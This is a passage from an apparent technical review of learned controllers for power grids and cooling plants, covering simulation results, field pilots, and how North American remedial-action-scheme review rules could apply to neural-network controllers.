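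A threshold of 99% would still be too high for most real grids. Operators have to keep the grid secure against the next contingency, and a line at 98% of its limit may go far above it when a neighbouring line fails. Grid2Op's standard rules do not require operators to prepare for this. The highest threshold also did best when the opponent was attacking lines, but survival was so short in those tests that the result is little evidence about secure operation. A better trigger might be the loading that a simulation predicts after the next contingency, which would keep the benefit of arming without waiting until a line is nearly full.

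Restricting the measurements had a less consistent effect. Networks given only line loadings survived 96.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for those also given generator output, demand and substation arrangement. Under attack, the networks with fewer measurements did slightly worse, and with different training settings another selection of measurements did better. Zetto and colleagues also chose to use only line loadings. With fewer inputs, a reviewer would have fewer sensors to consider as possible sources of controller error.

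When van der Sar and colleagues combined the best settings, the agent survived 96.9% of the time and used an average of only seven of the 133 available actions. A designer could train a controller with a long list of actions and then delete the ones it never uses. With 25 armed conditions, as in the theory section, a planner would have 175 cases to check instead of 3,325. The shortened list would depend heavily on the training scenarios, though. With the standard settings, agents trained against the opponent used about 91 of the 133 actions when lines were under attack.

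### A safety shield under test

Malik's April 2026 study used Grid2Op to test the shield described in the theory section, a safety filter that replaces risky actions with "do nothing". Malik compared a plain learned policy, the same kind of policy with the shield, and a two-level policy with the shield. In the two-level design, the upper level chooses a target arrangement for the grid, and a lower layer decides whether to carry it out.

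The hardest test disconnected a line on the grid with 14 substations. Each figure is an average over 20 runs, each lasting at most 200 steps, or just under 17 hours.

| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Learned policy alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

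The shield tripled the plain policy's survival time, so the limit improved performance in this test. The two-level policy did even better, and the shield blocked only one of its actions every four runs. The shield may therefore have contributed very little to that result, but Malik did not report how the two-level policy performed in this test without it.

A shield can't make up for a poor policy. Over 30 runs in normal conditions, the plain policy survived an average of 164 steps alone and 188 with the shield. A program that chose at random among the actions the shield allowed survived an average of only 102.

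The results on a larger grid are harder to interpret because every controller survived all 200 steps, including the plain policy without a shield, which leaves peak loading as the only useful comparison. It was 88% for the plain policy and 91% for the variant that relied on the shield alone. The shield could have raised peak loading by blocking useful actions, but Malik describes that variant in one place as a learned policy and in another as a random or simple one. With the two-level policy, adding the shield lowered peak loading from 98% to 87%.

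The size of the action set is also unclear. One description includes changes to generator output and substations, while another allows only "do nothing" and the disconnection of single lines, which would be 21 actions on the small grid. A reader therefore can't tell which actions the shield could block, or how much it restricted the controller.

### Load shedding: what a perfect policy could save

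Grid2Op can't provide the same comparison for load shedding relays, because the simulator balances generation and demand itself. The 60-hertz grid from the section on load shedding, with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, can serve as a rough example instead. Its fixed relays shed 6% of the load at 59.5 hertz and another 6% at each further drop of 0.2 hertz, with a delay of 0.1 seconds.

Suppose a learned policy replaces the first block. When frequency reaches 59.5 hertz, the policy estimates the deficit perfectly and sheds that amount plus one percentage point, with the same delay. The remaining relays stay as a backup, starting at 59.3 hertz. In the last column, a separate device prevents the policy from shedding more than 12% of the load.

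| Deficit | Fixed relays shed | Policy without a cap | Policy with a 12% cap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8% | 12% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 12% | 11% | 11% |
| 14% | 18% | 15% | 18% |

The cap does not worsen the policy's performance in the two smaller events. With a 14% deficit, the policy sheds its maximum of 12%, and frequency keeps falling until a relay sheds a whole extra block. The policy then does no better than the fixed relays. However, the cap also limits a false operation by the policy to 12% of the load, when it could otherwise shed every feeder it can reach.

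These figures are the most that any trained policy could save here, because a real one would make mistakes. If it estimated an 8% deficit as 6%, it would shed 7%, and the remaining 1% deficit would slowly lower the frequency until the backup relay acted. The total load shed would be 13%, more than the fixed relays would have shed. Governors, which the example leaves out, could probably cover such a small remainder. If the policy did nothing, the relays would still act, but 0.2 hertz lower than before. With a 10% deficit, the lowest frequency would be 59.07 hertz instead of 59.27.

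A trial therefore has to report both the load shed and the lowest frequency, because a policy can improve one while worsening the other. It should also report voltage, which was the problem in Spain and Portugal.

Many studies instead report how often a program picks the right action. In *Methodology for Small-Signal Stability Emergency Control in Low-Inertia Power Systems*, Senyuk, Beryozkina and colleagues (2025) trained programs to select an emergency action when a grid is at risk of growing oscillations. The best one, a large collection of decision trees, chose correctly in 98% of cases and took 0.07 milliseconds. Adding random noise to the measurements lowered its accuracy only to 97%. The program is fast enough, but it would choose wrongly 20 or 30 times in 1,000 events, and the harm would depend on which wrong action it chose. These errors would be tolerable if planners had checked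 every action on the list in every armed condition, as in the theory section. Without that check, a wrong choice could be worse than having no scheme.

### Frequency control: ramp limits narrow the gap

A learned replacement for AGC would have to be better than a simple controller that already works well. The five generating units from the section on AGC show how much it could improve on that controller. Together they can change their output by 50 megawatts a minute and have 100 megawatts of reserve in each direction. Suppose the area suddenly becomes 100 megawatts short.

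The settings of conventional AGC determine its total error. With an integral time of 100 seconds, the integral part of the correction grows each second by 1% of the ACE. It has to reach 100 megawatts before the ACE can settle at zero, so the shortage has to add up over time to 10,000 megawatt-seconds, or 167 megawatt-minutes. A perfect controller would order the full 100 megawatts at once. Delivering them under the ramp limit would take two minutes, and the shortage would add up to ½ × 100 × 2 = 100 megawatt-minutes. Without the limit, the shortage would be zero.

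A perfect controller could therefore eliminate all of the error if the units had no ramp limit, but only 40% of it if they had one. Steam turbines change output slowly even without a limit, so the operator loses performance mainly by limiting batteries.

A controller that knew about the shortage a minute ahead could recover some of the loss by starting to raise output early. The area would have a small surplus before the event and a smaller shortage after it, and the total error would fall to 50 megawatt-minutes. Prediction could also help with the frequency dips that occur when power stations change their schedules on the hour. But if the predicted shortage never came, the controller would have created an error of 50 megawatts where conventional AGC would have done nothing.

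*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) reports a similar effect of ramp limits in a Grid2Op experiment. It compares five versions of a method that corrects a controller after a hidden change in the equipment, with ten trials for each of five random seeds. After a severe loss, the correction could require more from generators than they could physically deliver. The simulator then cut every request down to the ramp limit, and the differences between the versions shrank. A good controller and a mediocre one can therefore look equally good in a test where the limits constantly restrict them.

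A stability requirement has a different drawback, since it can rule out some good networks, as with Kamal and colleagues' microgrid controller. Measuring the resulting loss in performance would require training the same network with and without the requirement and comparing how far frequency falls after the same disturbances.

### Learning only the arming level

A conventional scheme can also use learning only to choose its settings. Engineers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, tried this for the Jim Bridger power station with the utilities PacifiCorp and Idaho Power. *Adaptive RAS/SPS System Settings for Improving Grid Reliability and Asset Utilization* (Fan, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. The existing scheme would still select and trip the generators, and learning would provide only the weights in the formula for the arming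 level.

The engineers looked for better weights because the scheme's settings were cautious and a 2011 review had found that unnecessary trips were expensive. The scheme covered more than 600 grid states and 38 contingencies, and its settings came from an older scheme and engineering judgement. The estimated benefit of better settings was several hundred thousand dollars a year.

Fan and colleagues selected 365 sets of measurements, representing the range of conditions, from a year's total of 17,520. They generated 11,670 variations of one planning model of the western grid and found a close match for 295 of the 365. For each match, they raised the westward flow in steps of 20 megawatts and simulated contingencies in detail to find the highest flow at which voltage still recovered properly, which was the figure the learned formula had to predict.

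Only 116 of the 295 series were usable. Many of the others would not start in the detailed simulation, partly because some equipment models were inaccurate or out of date. There were 100 possible inputs, such as line flows and voltages, and many of them rose and fell together. With so few examples and so many related inputs, a formula can match the examples closely and still be wrong about new conditions. Linear regression, which gives each input one weight, performed better than a neural network. Fan and colleagues attributed this to the shortage of data and expected both methods to improve with more.

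The simpler method was also easier to review, so in this case making the result readable did not reduce accuracy. The experiment did not measure how many unnecessary trips the new weights would prevent. Fan and colleagues compared predicted and simulated limits for 12 randomly chosen cases, and explain that nobody could test the weights on the live system without a second, separate scheme.

The project did not get far beyond this stage. Staff from the two utilities tried the software on a PNNL server. PNNL lists reports, presentations and a patent granted in June 2021 among the results, but no use on the live scheme. The latest publication it lists for the project is also from 2021. *Physics-informed Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Generator Out-of-step Protection* (2024) describes a later PNNL design in which the learned agent has more authority, since it would identify and disconnect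 the affected generators itself.

An error in a learned arming level has a predictable effect because, under the Jim Bridger formula, the scheme normally trips one megawatt for every megawatt of flow above the level. Suppose the flow is 2,000 megawatts and the grid needs tripping only above 1,850, so the scheme should trip 150 megawatts. A cautious level of 1,700 trips 300 megawatts, twice what is necessary. A learned level of 1,830 trips 170. A learned level of 1,900 trips only 100, which is 50 too little, and the grid may become unstable.

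Restricting the learned level to a fixed range, say from 1,700 to 1,800, either makes online learning unnecessary or fails to make it safe. If planners have shown that 1,800 is safe in every condition where the scheme is armed, the range guarantees enough tripping, but they could then fix the level at 1,800, which would trip less than any lower level in the range. If 1,800 is safe only in some conditions, the range doesn't guarantee enough tripping in the others.

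Learning is more useful here before the scheme goes into service. A learning algorithm can generate candidate weights for hundreds of grid states, and planners can simulate each candidate, reject the ones that fail, and store the rest in a table. The scheme then contains only fixed numbers that someone has checked, and it doesn't matter to the reviewer how the engineers found them. However, the table can't adapt to a condition nobody included.

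Ordinary optimisation could also fill such a table. *Optimal Design and Cascading Failure Evaluation of Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) calculates in advance which generators a scheme should trip when a particular line is overloaded, with a penalty for each generator on the list. The scheme takes the same action whatever caused the overload. A table optimised this way is a fairer baseline for a learned method than settings engineers chose cautiously years ago.

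### What the simulations leave out

In most of these experiments, the controller and the test use the same model of the grid. Malik's shield predicts the effect of each action with the simulator that then carries it out, and the searches through action lists have the same advantage. On a real grid, the predictions would contain errors, and Malik acknowledges that a real shield would need a fast and reliable approximation. The results therefore show how well a filter or a search works with a nearly perfect model. They do not include the performance lost to the wide safety margin that an imperfect model would require.

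The simulator also determines which failures can occur. Because Grid2Op handles voltage and the balance of power, no agent tested there could cause a voltage collapse like the one in Spain and Portugal, or learn to prevent one. The five-minute steps also don't show anything that happens within a second of a fault. PNNL's work also has a gap, because 179 of the 295 series never produced a result. If those series represented unusual conditions, the learned weights would be least reliable in the conditions the scheme had encountered least.

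Researchers have paid less attention to bad data than to random noise. Senyuk and colleagues tested noise, which varies from one reading to the next and partly averages out. Malik's agents received the complete state of the simulated grid. The measurement that misled TenneT's controller in 2019 was frozen at one value. An experimenter could test this kind of fault by holding one line-flow reading constant for an hour while the simulated flow changes, and giving the same false value to the controller, the filter and the arming logic.

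Testing for rare events takes far more runs than most of these studies used. The two-level policy with the shield survived all 20 runs after a line outage, but by the formula from the section on operating counts, this is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The tests on the larger grid used five runs unless Malik specified otherwise, and five runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. More runs would narrow these ranges, but only for the kinds of outage that the experimenter programmed. If a dangerous combination occurs in one scenario out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 random scenarios has a 90% chance of missing it.

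## Learned controllers in live operation

Few learned controllers have operated a real grid directly, and the published accounts omit most of the limits they operated under. The clearest recent case is a pilot in one county in China. Learned controllers in the cooling plants of data centres and large buildings provide better evidence, because the engineers who ran the plants described both the limits and the results.

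### Direct control on the grid

A learned system acts directly if its commands reach the equipment without an operator carrying them out. It is unclear whether Grid Mind, the best-known early project, meets that test. *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019) presented the project as a step towards autonomous dispatch, and the utility in China's Jiangsu province installed a version in its control centre in November 2019. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes how it worked on one city's grid, with 45 substations and 12 generators at five power plants. Every five minutes, a neural network read the voltages and line flows and chose a voltage target for each plant. The aim was to reduce losses while keeping voltages between 97% and 107% of their nominal value and lines within their ratings.

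In six weeks the program processed 7,249 snapshots of the grid. The effects of its settings were predicted with power-flow calculations on live measurements. It found valid settings for 99.41% of the snapshots. Voltage was outside its limits in 1,019 snapshots, and the new settings would have corrected it completely in 1,014. Losses would have fallen by an average of 3.6%. Direct control was still a separate pilot, in which the program would switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone. It is unclear what became of that pilot.

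A reviewer would also want to know what the system does when a decision produces no valid settings, which Diao and colleagues don't explain. At one decision every five minutes, a 0.59% failure rate means this happens once or twice a day. Their example range for voltage targets, 90% to 110% of nominal, is wider than the range they wanted to keep voltages in, so limiting the targets would not by itself prevent a bad voltage.

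The more recent county pilot does appear to involve direct control. According to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026), a dispatch program trained by reinforcement learning responded on 12 June to a surge in solar output in Xinchang County. Power had begun to flow backwards, from local networks towards the main grid. The program ordered hydropower units to stop, changed how five local lines were operating, and eliminated the reverse flow.

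Xinhua, China's state news agency, also reports that the share of local renewable energy used rose by about 32% from a year earlier. Weather, demand and better solar forecasts could explain part of the increase. The account does not mention any cap on the program's actions, whether a dispatcher approved the commands, or what would take over if the program failed.

Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, found that utilities in the United States are still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation. Their main example of a system that acts on the grid is software at Entergy Louisiana, which reportedly prevented 536 outages. Much of the software's work is predicting which transformers are about to fail so that crews can replace them. Stewart and colleagues say it also reroutes power automatically, but they don't make clear whether a learned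 model or conventional switching logic controls the rerouting.

Researchers at three European grid operators helped write *RL2Grid* (2025), a paper that presents a set of test problems for learned controllers. It concludes that existing methods struggle with the uncertainty and hard physical limits of real systems.

### Advice in the control room

Grid operators use machine learning much more widely for forecasts and advice than for control. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists its current uses as forecasting battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers, along with a tool under development to find errors in market prices. It includes control only among possible future uses. ERCOT attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining how the models reach their answers.

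California's grid operator is testing an assistant that reads outage reports, matches them with grid data and summarises them for staff. China Southern Power Grid has a program that drafts plans for local networks in ten minutes (Shein, 2026, *China Southern Power Grid unveils AI to plan grids in 10 minutes*). CIGRÉ, the international association of grid engineers, surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries in 2022 and 2023. CIGRÉ's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* selects five uses for in-depth study, including forecasting, alarm management and relieving overloaded lines, and mostly treats them as support for human operators.

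Even programs that choose switching actions often serve as advisers to control-room staff. *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans, 2020) describes a program trained to run a small standard test grid by switching connections, and presents such programs as a source of suggestions for staff.

If an advisory tool stops working, the grid is unaffected and the operator continues without it. The operator can also reject a suggestion for reasons the program has no data on, such as a repair crew working near a line. This review becomes less reliable as the number of suggestions grows. A program that makes one every five minutes produces 288 a day, and checking each for one minute would take almost five hours. An operator who approves them without checking has effectively given the program direct control, without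 the automatic checks that engineers would build for a program meant to have it. Advice is also useless for a scheme that has to trip a generator within five cycles, because an operator cannot react that quickly.

### From advice to control in Google's data centres

From 2016, a program recommended settings for the cooling systems in Google's data centres, and staff applied them. The staff learned some useful practices from the program, such as spreading the cooling over more machines, but found that following its recommendations took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe its replacement, which controlled the cooling directly.

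Every five minutes, the program collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The program discarded any actions that broke the operators' limits or whose effects it could not predict confidently, then chose the most efficient of the rest. The data centre's own control system checked the choice against a second set of limits before carrying it out.

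Operators could switch the plant from AI control back to its ordinary rules at any time. If the program broke a safety limit, the system automatically made a gradual transfer to a neutral state. This resembles the Simplex architecture, except that a Simplex switch has to act before the plant leaves its safe region. Google could probably accept a later switch because a building full of servers takes time to overheat, but grid frequency can fall too quickly to allow one.

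Google also restricted the program to a narrower range of settings than the plant could use. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some energy savings, but they do not give the range or the amount of savings lost. Efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. Because the baseline came from an earlier period, differences in weather and equipment could explain some of the improvement.

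Later writers have treated Google's results with some caution. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recalls criticism that Google's 2016 claim of a 40% reduction, which came from the advisory version, was neither peer reviewed nor reproducible. It contrasts that claim with a well-documented 17.9% cost reduction at Google's data centres from model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a plan using a model of the plant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the 2018 system as confirmed reinforcement learning. A reviewer would face much the same problem whether or not it was, since neural networks fitted to data predicted the effect of every action. It is unclear whether the 2018 system is still running.

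### A controlled trial in two chiller plants

Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind later worked with Trane, a maker of building controls, to try a similar method at two sites. One was a university campus, and the other combined shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of the limits on any learned controller discussed here.

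The controller could adjust 12 settings, including which machines were on. Every five minutes it sampled 100,000 combinations that satisfied 59 fixed constraints on its actions. It then predicted the effect of each on 24 measured quantities, such as temperatures and flows, and kept an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ *u*,

where *u* is the limit, μ is the average prediction of several neural networks, σ is how much they disagree, and α sets how cautious the controller is. For example, suppose the limit on a water temperature is 8 °C and α is 1. If the networks predict 7.6 °C on average and differ by 0.3, the action passes, because the sum is 7.9. If they differ by 0.5, the sum is 8.1 and the controller discards the action.

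The 59 constraints on actions hold whatever the networks predict. The check on the 24 measured quantities is less reliable, because it works only if the networks' predictions are right. The controller also occasionally favoured permitted actions whose effect on energy use was uncertain, so that it could learn from the result. Such experiments are acceptable in a chiller plant but would not be in a scheme that disconnects customers.

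Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's rule-based one for three months, then compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site, and stayed within the limits on measured quantities about as often as the rule-based one did. This comparison is much stronger than Google's earlier one, and engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. The savings leave out the first two hours after each change of controller, so they don't account for any extra energy used because of the switch.

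The table compares the published limits of the four systems.

| | Jiangsu voltage control | Xinchang dispatch | Google cooling | Two chiller plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it may act | Every 5 minutes | Not stated | Every 5 minutes in AI mode | Every 5 minutes on alternate days |
| What it may change | Voltage targets at 5 power plants | At least some hydropower units and 5 lines | Cooling settings | 12 settings |
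| By how much and how fast | Range of targets; no speed limit stated | Not stated | Narrowed range, no figures | 59 constraints on actions |
| Who can switch it off | Not stated | Not stated | Data-centre operators | Building control system has a switch |
| What takes over | Not stated | Not stated | On-site rules | Trane's rule-based controller |

### Longer runs

Two other industrial systems have run for longer. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained a controller only on past records and then let it run the cooling units of a working data centre. Over about 2,000 hours, it reduced cooling energy use by 14% to 21% without breaking any operating limit.

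A controller trained by reinforcement learning ran a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan for almost a year before ENEOS formally adopted it, according to Yokogawa (2023), which supplied the controller. Yokogawa's later article, *"A world's first" is now routine*, reports that the controller is still in use and controls equipment that had been difficult to automate. Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, so the evidence for this record comes mainly from the companies involved.

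### Problems that appeared only in live use

Luo and colleagues encountered several problems that a simulator would probably have missed, since a simulator includes only the problems its designers think of. Temperature sensors drifted, and their readings jumped when someone recalibrated them. Chillers lost efficiency as dirt built up and recovered when staff cleaned them. Engineers also changed, several times during the trial, the software that carried out the controller's commands.

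The limits also caused trouble. Building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but had never needed to write down every rule in mathematical form. Some of the rules they supplied conflicted, leaving the controller with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the rule-based controller broke them too. A grid operator adding limits to a learned controller could expect similar conflicts and would need to find them before an emergency.

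The historical data also caused a problem, because the old controller had followed fixed rules and many settings hardly changed in its records. The neural networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and demand without using the settings, and their predictions still looked accurate. Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. Grid records have the same weakness, since operators and automatic schemes tend to respond to similar conditions in similar ways.

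Engineers can catch some of these problems before giving a controller any authority. *LC-Opt* (2025), a set of test problems for liquid cooling, proposes a "shadow mode", like the monitoring mode at Jim Bridger, in which engineers log the controller's decisions on live data without applying them. This lets them find bad sensors and strange decisions, but they can't see how the plant responds to the learned controller until it has control, because in shadow mode the existing controller still runs the plant.

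Performance can also decline after a successful start. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that learned controllers have got worse in the field as conditions changed, and that evidence from deployment lags behind the development of new methods. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day, which helped the controller adapt but meant that any approval of the networks themselves would have lasted only a day.

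### Why a good record says little about emergencies

A long run without violations is weaker evidence of a low violation rate than it may seem. By the same reasoning as for correct operations of a remedial action scheme, 2,000 hours without a violation are compatible with a true average of one every 667 hours, or about four weeks.

That estimate applies only to the conditions in which the controller ran. Britain had two major load-shedding events in 25 years, so a three-month trial there would have had about a 2% chance of including one. Even if the controller had handled that event correctly, its failure rate in such events could still have been as high as 95%. Collecting more data from ordinary operation hardly helps. Grid Mind's 7,249 snapshots all came from six weeks of one winter, and two snapshots taken five minutes apart are often nearly identical.

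Performance in ordinary conditions can also be a poor guide to performance under stress. In the chiller plants, the learned controller saved less energy in hot weather and at high demand, probably because it had fewer choices when the machines were near full capacity. An earlier simulated test of Grid Mind showed a similar pattern. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020), two sets of voltage targets were enough for every scenario with all lines in service, but the program succeeded in only 83.8% of cases when one line was out.

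Emergencies may also make a learned safety check less reliable. The predictions of the networks in the chiller plants should differ more in unfamiliar conditions, which would make the controller more cautious. But all the networks learned from the same records, so they could also make the same wrong prediction.

The cooling trials are therefore most relevant to slow grid tasks, such as setting voltage targets or sharing out AGC corrections, where a fallback has minutes to take over. They are much less relevant to remedial action schemes or load shedding. Engineers can still use a live trial to test the parts that an emergency would depend on by causing failures on purpose. They can cut the communication link, freeze a measurement or order a switch to the fallback on the hottest day of the year, and see whether the limits hold. The chiller plants alternated between controllers daily, so engineers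 saw dozens of changeovers in three months, but all of them were planned.

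## What a reviewer could ask of a learned controller

Before a new remedial action scheme (RAS) goes into service in North America, the reliability coordinator checks it against twelve points, eight on design and four on implementation. The checklist is attached to NERC's standard, *Remedial Action Schemes*, which allows four full calendar months for the review unless the coordinator and the scheme's owner agree on another schedule. None of the points depends on how the owner developed the scheme's logic, so a coordinator could apply them to a neural network.

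The controller in the following example is imaginary. The answers are inferences from the wording of the standard, not rulings by NERC or any coordinator.

Six generating units of 300 megawatts each supply a city over three lines. If a line fails at high flow, some units have to trip within five cycles, or 83 milliseconds, to keep the others stable. A neural network reads fifty measurements and chooses which units to trip. It may trip up to three, so it has 42 possible actions, including doing nothing. A separate device blocks every other command. A separate computer arms the controller when the total flow exceeds 1,000 megawatts. If the controller is out of service, operators keep the flow below that level.

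### Arming

The coordinator has to verify that the arming conditions suit the scheme's purpose and that the owner has clearly described how arming works. Ordinary evidence would be enough. Planners could raise the flow in steps, simulate the loss of each line, and show that the grid stays stable without any tripping up to 1,000 megawatts. The arming computer compares one number with one threshold, so a reviewer can check it without looking at the network. Automatic arming also has to keep working if a single component fails, so the owner would need a second arming computer or some other backup.

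If the network itself decided when to arm, the weights would be the only mechanism the owner could describe. A high training score would not show the flow at which the network starts to act, because the score is an average over many simulated cases.

A learned controller also needs an arming condition that a conventional scheme may not need. If its engineers never simulated the grid with one line out for maintenance, the arming computer should keep the controller unarmed whenever a line is out, and operators should reduce the flow to what the two remaining lines can carry safely without the controller.

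### Matching actions to conditions

The hardest point to satisfy is that the logic "appropriately correlates desired actions (outputs) with events and conditions (inputs)". For a conventional scheme, the reviewer checks this by reading the logic table. The owner must submit the detection logic and the settings that control the scheme. The owner of a learned controller could comply by sending a file of two million weights, but the reviewer would learn almost nothing from it.

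A reviewer could usefully ask for a list, written before training, of the acceptable actions for each condition. The owner could then run the controller on 100,000 simulated events and compare its choices with the list. If it chose an unacceptable action in 20 of them, the reviewer could study each of those 20. They might all involve low voltage at the same substation, in which case the owner could leave the controller unarmed in that condition. The other 99,980 results would be good evidence that the controller chooses acceptable actions, but only in events like those simulated.

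The blocking device could also enforce the list for each condition, as in action masking. A chart of the measurements that most influenced a decision would be weaker evidence, because it could help an engineer find a mistake in that decision but not rule out mistakes in others.

Owners also have to summarise the studies behind a scheme, including the study years, the grid conditions and the contingencies. For a learned controller, this summary should include the training simulations. A reviewer could then see which contingencies the engineers left out of training and look for problems there.

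### Wrong operation

The owner has to identify the effects of both inadvertent operation and failure to operate. The two failure tests described earlier then apply, but they might not cover a bad choice that a neural network makes when no component is faulty.

The coordinator can close this loophole. *Remedial Action Schemes* lists devices that take in measurements and make decisions as typical components of a scheme, and the coordinator has the final say on what counts as a component. A coordinator could therefore treat the network as a component that might issue any of its 42 actions at any time. Planners would simulate each action under each of the 25 armed conditions, for a total of 1,050 cases, and the results would hold for any network.

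Failure to act is a harder problem, because the grid would have to meet its performance requirements even if the network did nothing. The owner could add a conventional table that sets a minimum number of units to trip, but this would remove part of the benefit of learning. Suppose a line fails when the flow is 1,500 megawatts. Planners have shown that the other two lines can always carry 1,000, so the table requires tripping two units. In favourable conditions the lines could carry 1,200, and tripping one unit would be enough. A network might learn to recognise those conditions, but the table would still make it trip two.

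The network would still choose which two or three units to trip, from 35 possible combinations. This could be useful if some units restart much faster than others. But the owner would have to compare the benefit with that of a simple priority list, which needs no training.

### Interactions

The coordinator also checks that the scheme does not interfere with other schemes or with ordinary protection. In the standard's example, a scheme that rearranges the grid changes how much current flows into a short circuit, which can make the settings of nearby relays unsuitable. Tripping three generators could have a similar effect. Planners would have to simulate every permitted action with the nearby schemes and relays. Even if the controller had tripped units 1 and 2 in nearly every training case, it could still choose others, so a record of its usual choices would not be enough.

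Each coordinator keeps a database that other companies can use to judge whether a scheme might affect their own grids. An entry describes the conditions that start the scheme and the actions it takes, including the maximum megawatts of any load or generation it sheds. The entry for this controller should therefore list 900 megawatts and all six units, even if the controller usually trips only 300 megawatts.

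Stewart and colleagues list synchronised responses that destabilise frequency or voltage among the risks of using AI on the grid. This could happen if several owners bought the same trained controller and the copies all responded to the same disturbance. Each owner's study might look fine on its own, so the coordinator would have to ask whether anyone nearby uses the same product.

### Timing and testing

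Timing is relatively easy to check. An ordinary feed-forward network does the same number of calculations for every decision, so its computing time varies little. The owner can measure the whole delay, from the loss of the line to the opening of the generator's breaker, and compare it with the 83-millisecond limit.

The design must also make periodic testing practical. A functional test uses the settings and logic in service, so engineers would have to test the exact file of weights that is running. The test also needs written expected results, which the owner's list of acceptable actions would already provide.

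A correct operation in a real event can reasonably count as a test of a scheme with fixed logic, but it is weak evidence about a learned controller that has been retrained since.

If a test or a real event reveals a deficiency, the owner has six months to develop a corrective action plan, which by definition must remedy a specific problem. A plan to "retrain the controller" would be too vague. The owner would have to show that the new version handles the failed case correctly and handles other cases no worse than before.

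### Does retraining need a new review?

A scheme needs a new review when its owner makes a functional change. That covers changes to the conditions it monitors, its actions, its redundancy, its hardware beyond like-for-like replacement, or its logic beyond correcting existing errors. Changing only a threshold doesn't count. In the standard's example, a scheme arms when the combined flow on two lines exceeds 500 megawatts, and the owner may lower that threshold to 450 without a new review.

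The effect of retraining can be harder to predict than the effect of changing a threshold, even though both change only stored numbers and leave the inputs, outputs, hardware and program the same. When an operator lowers a threshold from 500 to 450 megawatts, the scheme still arms in every case it did before, and also arms for flows between 450 and 500 megawatts.

Changing weights is different even in a very small formula. Let *a* and *b* be the flows on the two lines, and suppose the rule changes from

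*a* + *b* > 500 to 1.2*a* + 0.8*b* > 500.

With flows of 200 and 310 megawatts, the old rule adds them to get 510 and arms the scheme, but the new rule gives 488 and leaves it unarmed. With flows of 300 and 190, the old rule gives 490 and leaves it unarmed, but the new rule gives 512 and arms it. The new rule is stricter in some conditions and looser in others, and in a network with two million weights, nobody can work out by hand which conditions those are.

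The standard's example of replacing a relay is a closer comparison. An owner who replaces an electromechanical relay with a programmable one doesn't need a review if they use only the same functions, but does need one if they use the new relay to add logic. By this reasoning, retraining is a change of logic unless the owner can show that the controller's responses have stayed the same.

The exemption for correcting errors is also risky for learned controllers. An engineer can fix one wrong line in a logic table without changing the others, but retraining a network to fix one wrong response can alter many others. Under the existing documents, the owner of a device that performs several functions already has to explain how staff upgrade its firmware, the software built into it, and how they take the RAS into account. A coordinator could ask the same about new weights.

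Reviewing every new version in full would be slow. If the owner retrained the network every month and each review took four months, the network would be several versions out of date by the time the coordinator approved it. Reviews of large schemes in the West can also involve a specialist panel that typically meets three times a year, according to WECC's *Western Interconnection RAS Review* (2019). One reason to involve the panel is that a failure to act or a wrong operation could cause the loss of 1,000 megawatts of generation or more. The imaginary controller would need the panel's review because, although its cap limits a wrong operation to 900 megawatts, a failure to act could let all six units become unstable and disconnect, a loss of up to 1,800 megawatts.

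A coordinator could instead approve the limits outside the network and a fixed procedure for retraining. Each new version would have to pass the same tests, and the owner would report every test case in which it chose a different action from the previous version. If the blocking device enforced both the minimum number of units and the list of permitted actions, retraining could change only the choice among acceptable actions, so it could reasonably be treated like a new setting. Without those limits, retraining should be treated as new logic.

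A change to the grid can require new inputs to a learned controller as well as retraining. In another of the standard's examples, a scheme monitors two lines from a power station, and the utility later connects new customers partway along one of them. The scheme then has to monitor three lines, which requires new inputs and a new review. A controller trained on the old grid would have no input for the third line. The coordinator has to consider such plans at the start, and the planning coordinator checks again every five years. Texas RE (2025), which monitors compliance in Texas, reminded owners that the first of these evaluations was due by 1 January 2026 for schemes already in service when the standard took effect.

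### Controllers that escape the review

The review applies only to schemes that meet NERC's definition of a RAS, which WECC reproduces with its fourteen exclusions. Several of the excluded types could have learned versions:

| Excluded from the definition | Learned version that might escape review |
|---|---|
| Underfrequency load shedding (UFLS) by distributed relays only | Relays that estimate the power deficit with a neural network |
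| Automatic generation control (AGC) | A network that sets generators' outputs |
| Remote switching of capacitors and reactors to regulate voltage, where staff would otherwise do it by hand | A voltage controller like the pilot planned in Jiangsu |
| Automatic sequences that only an operator can start | A learned switching plan that runs when an operator clicks "accept" |

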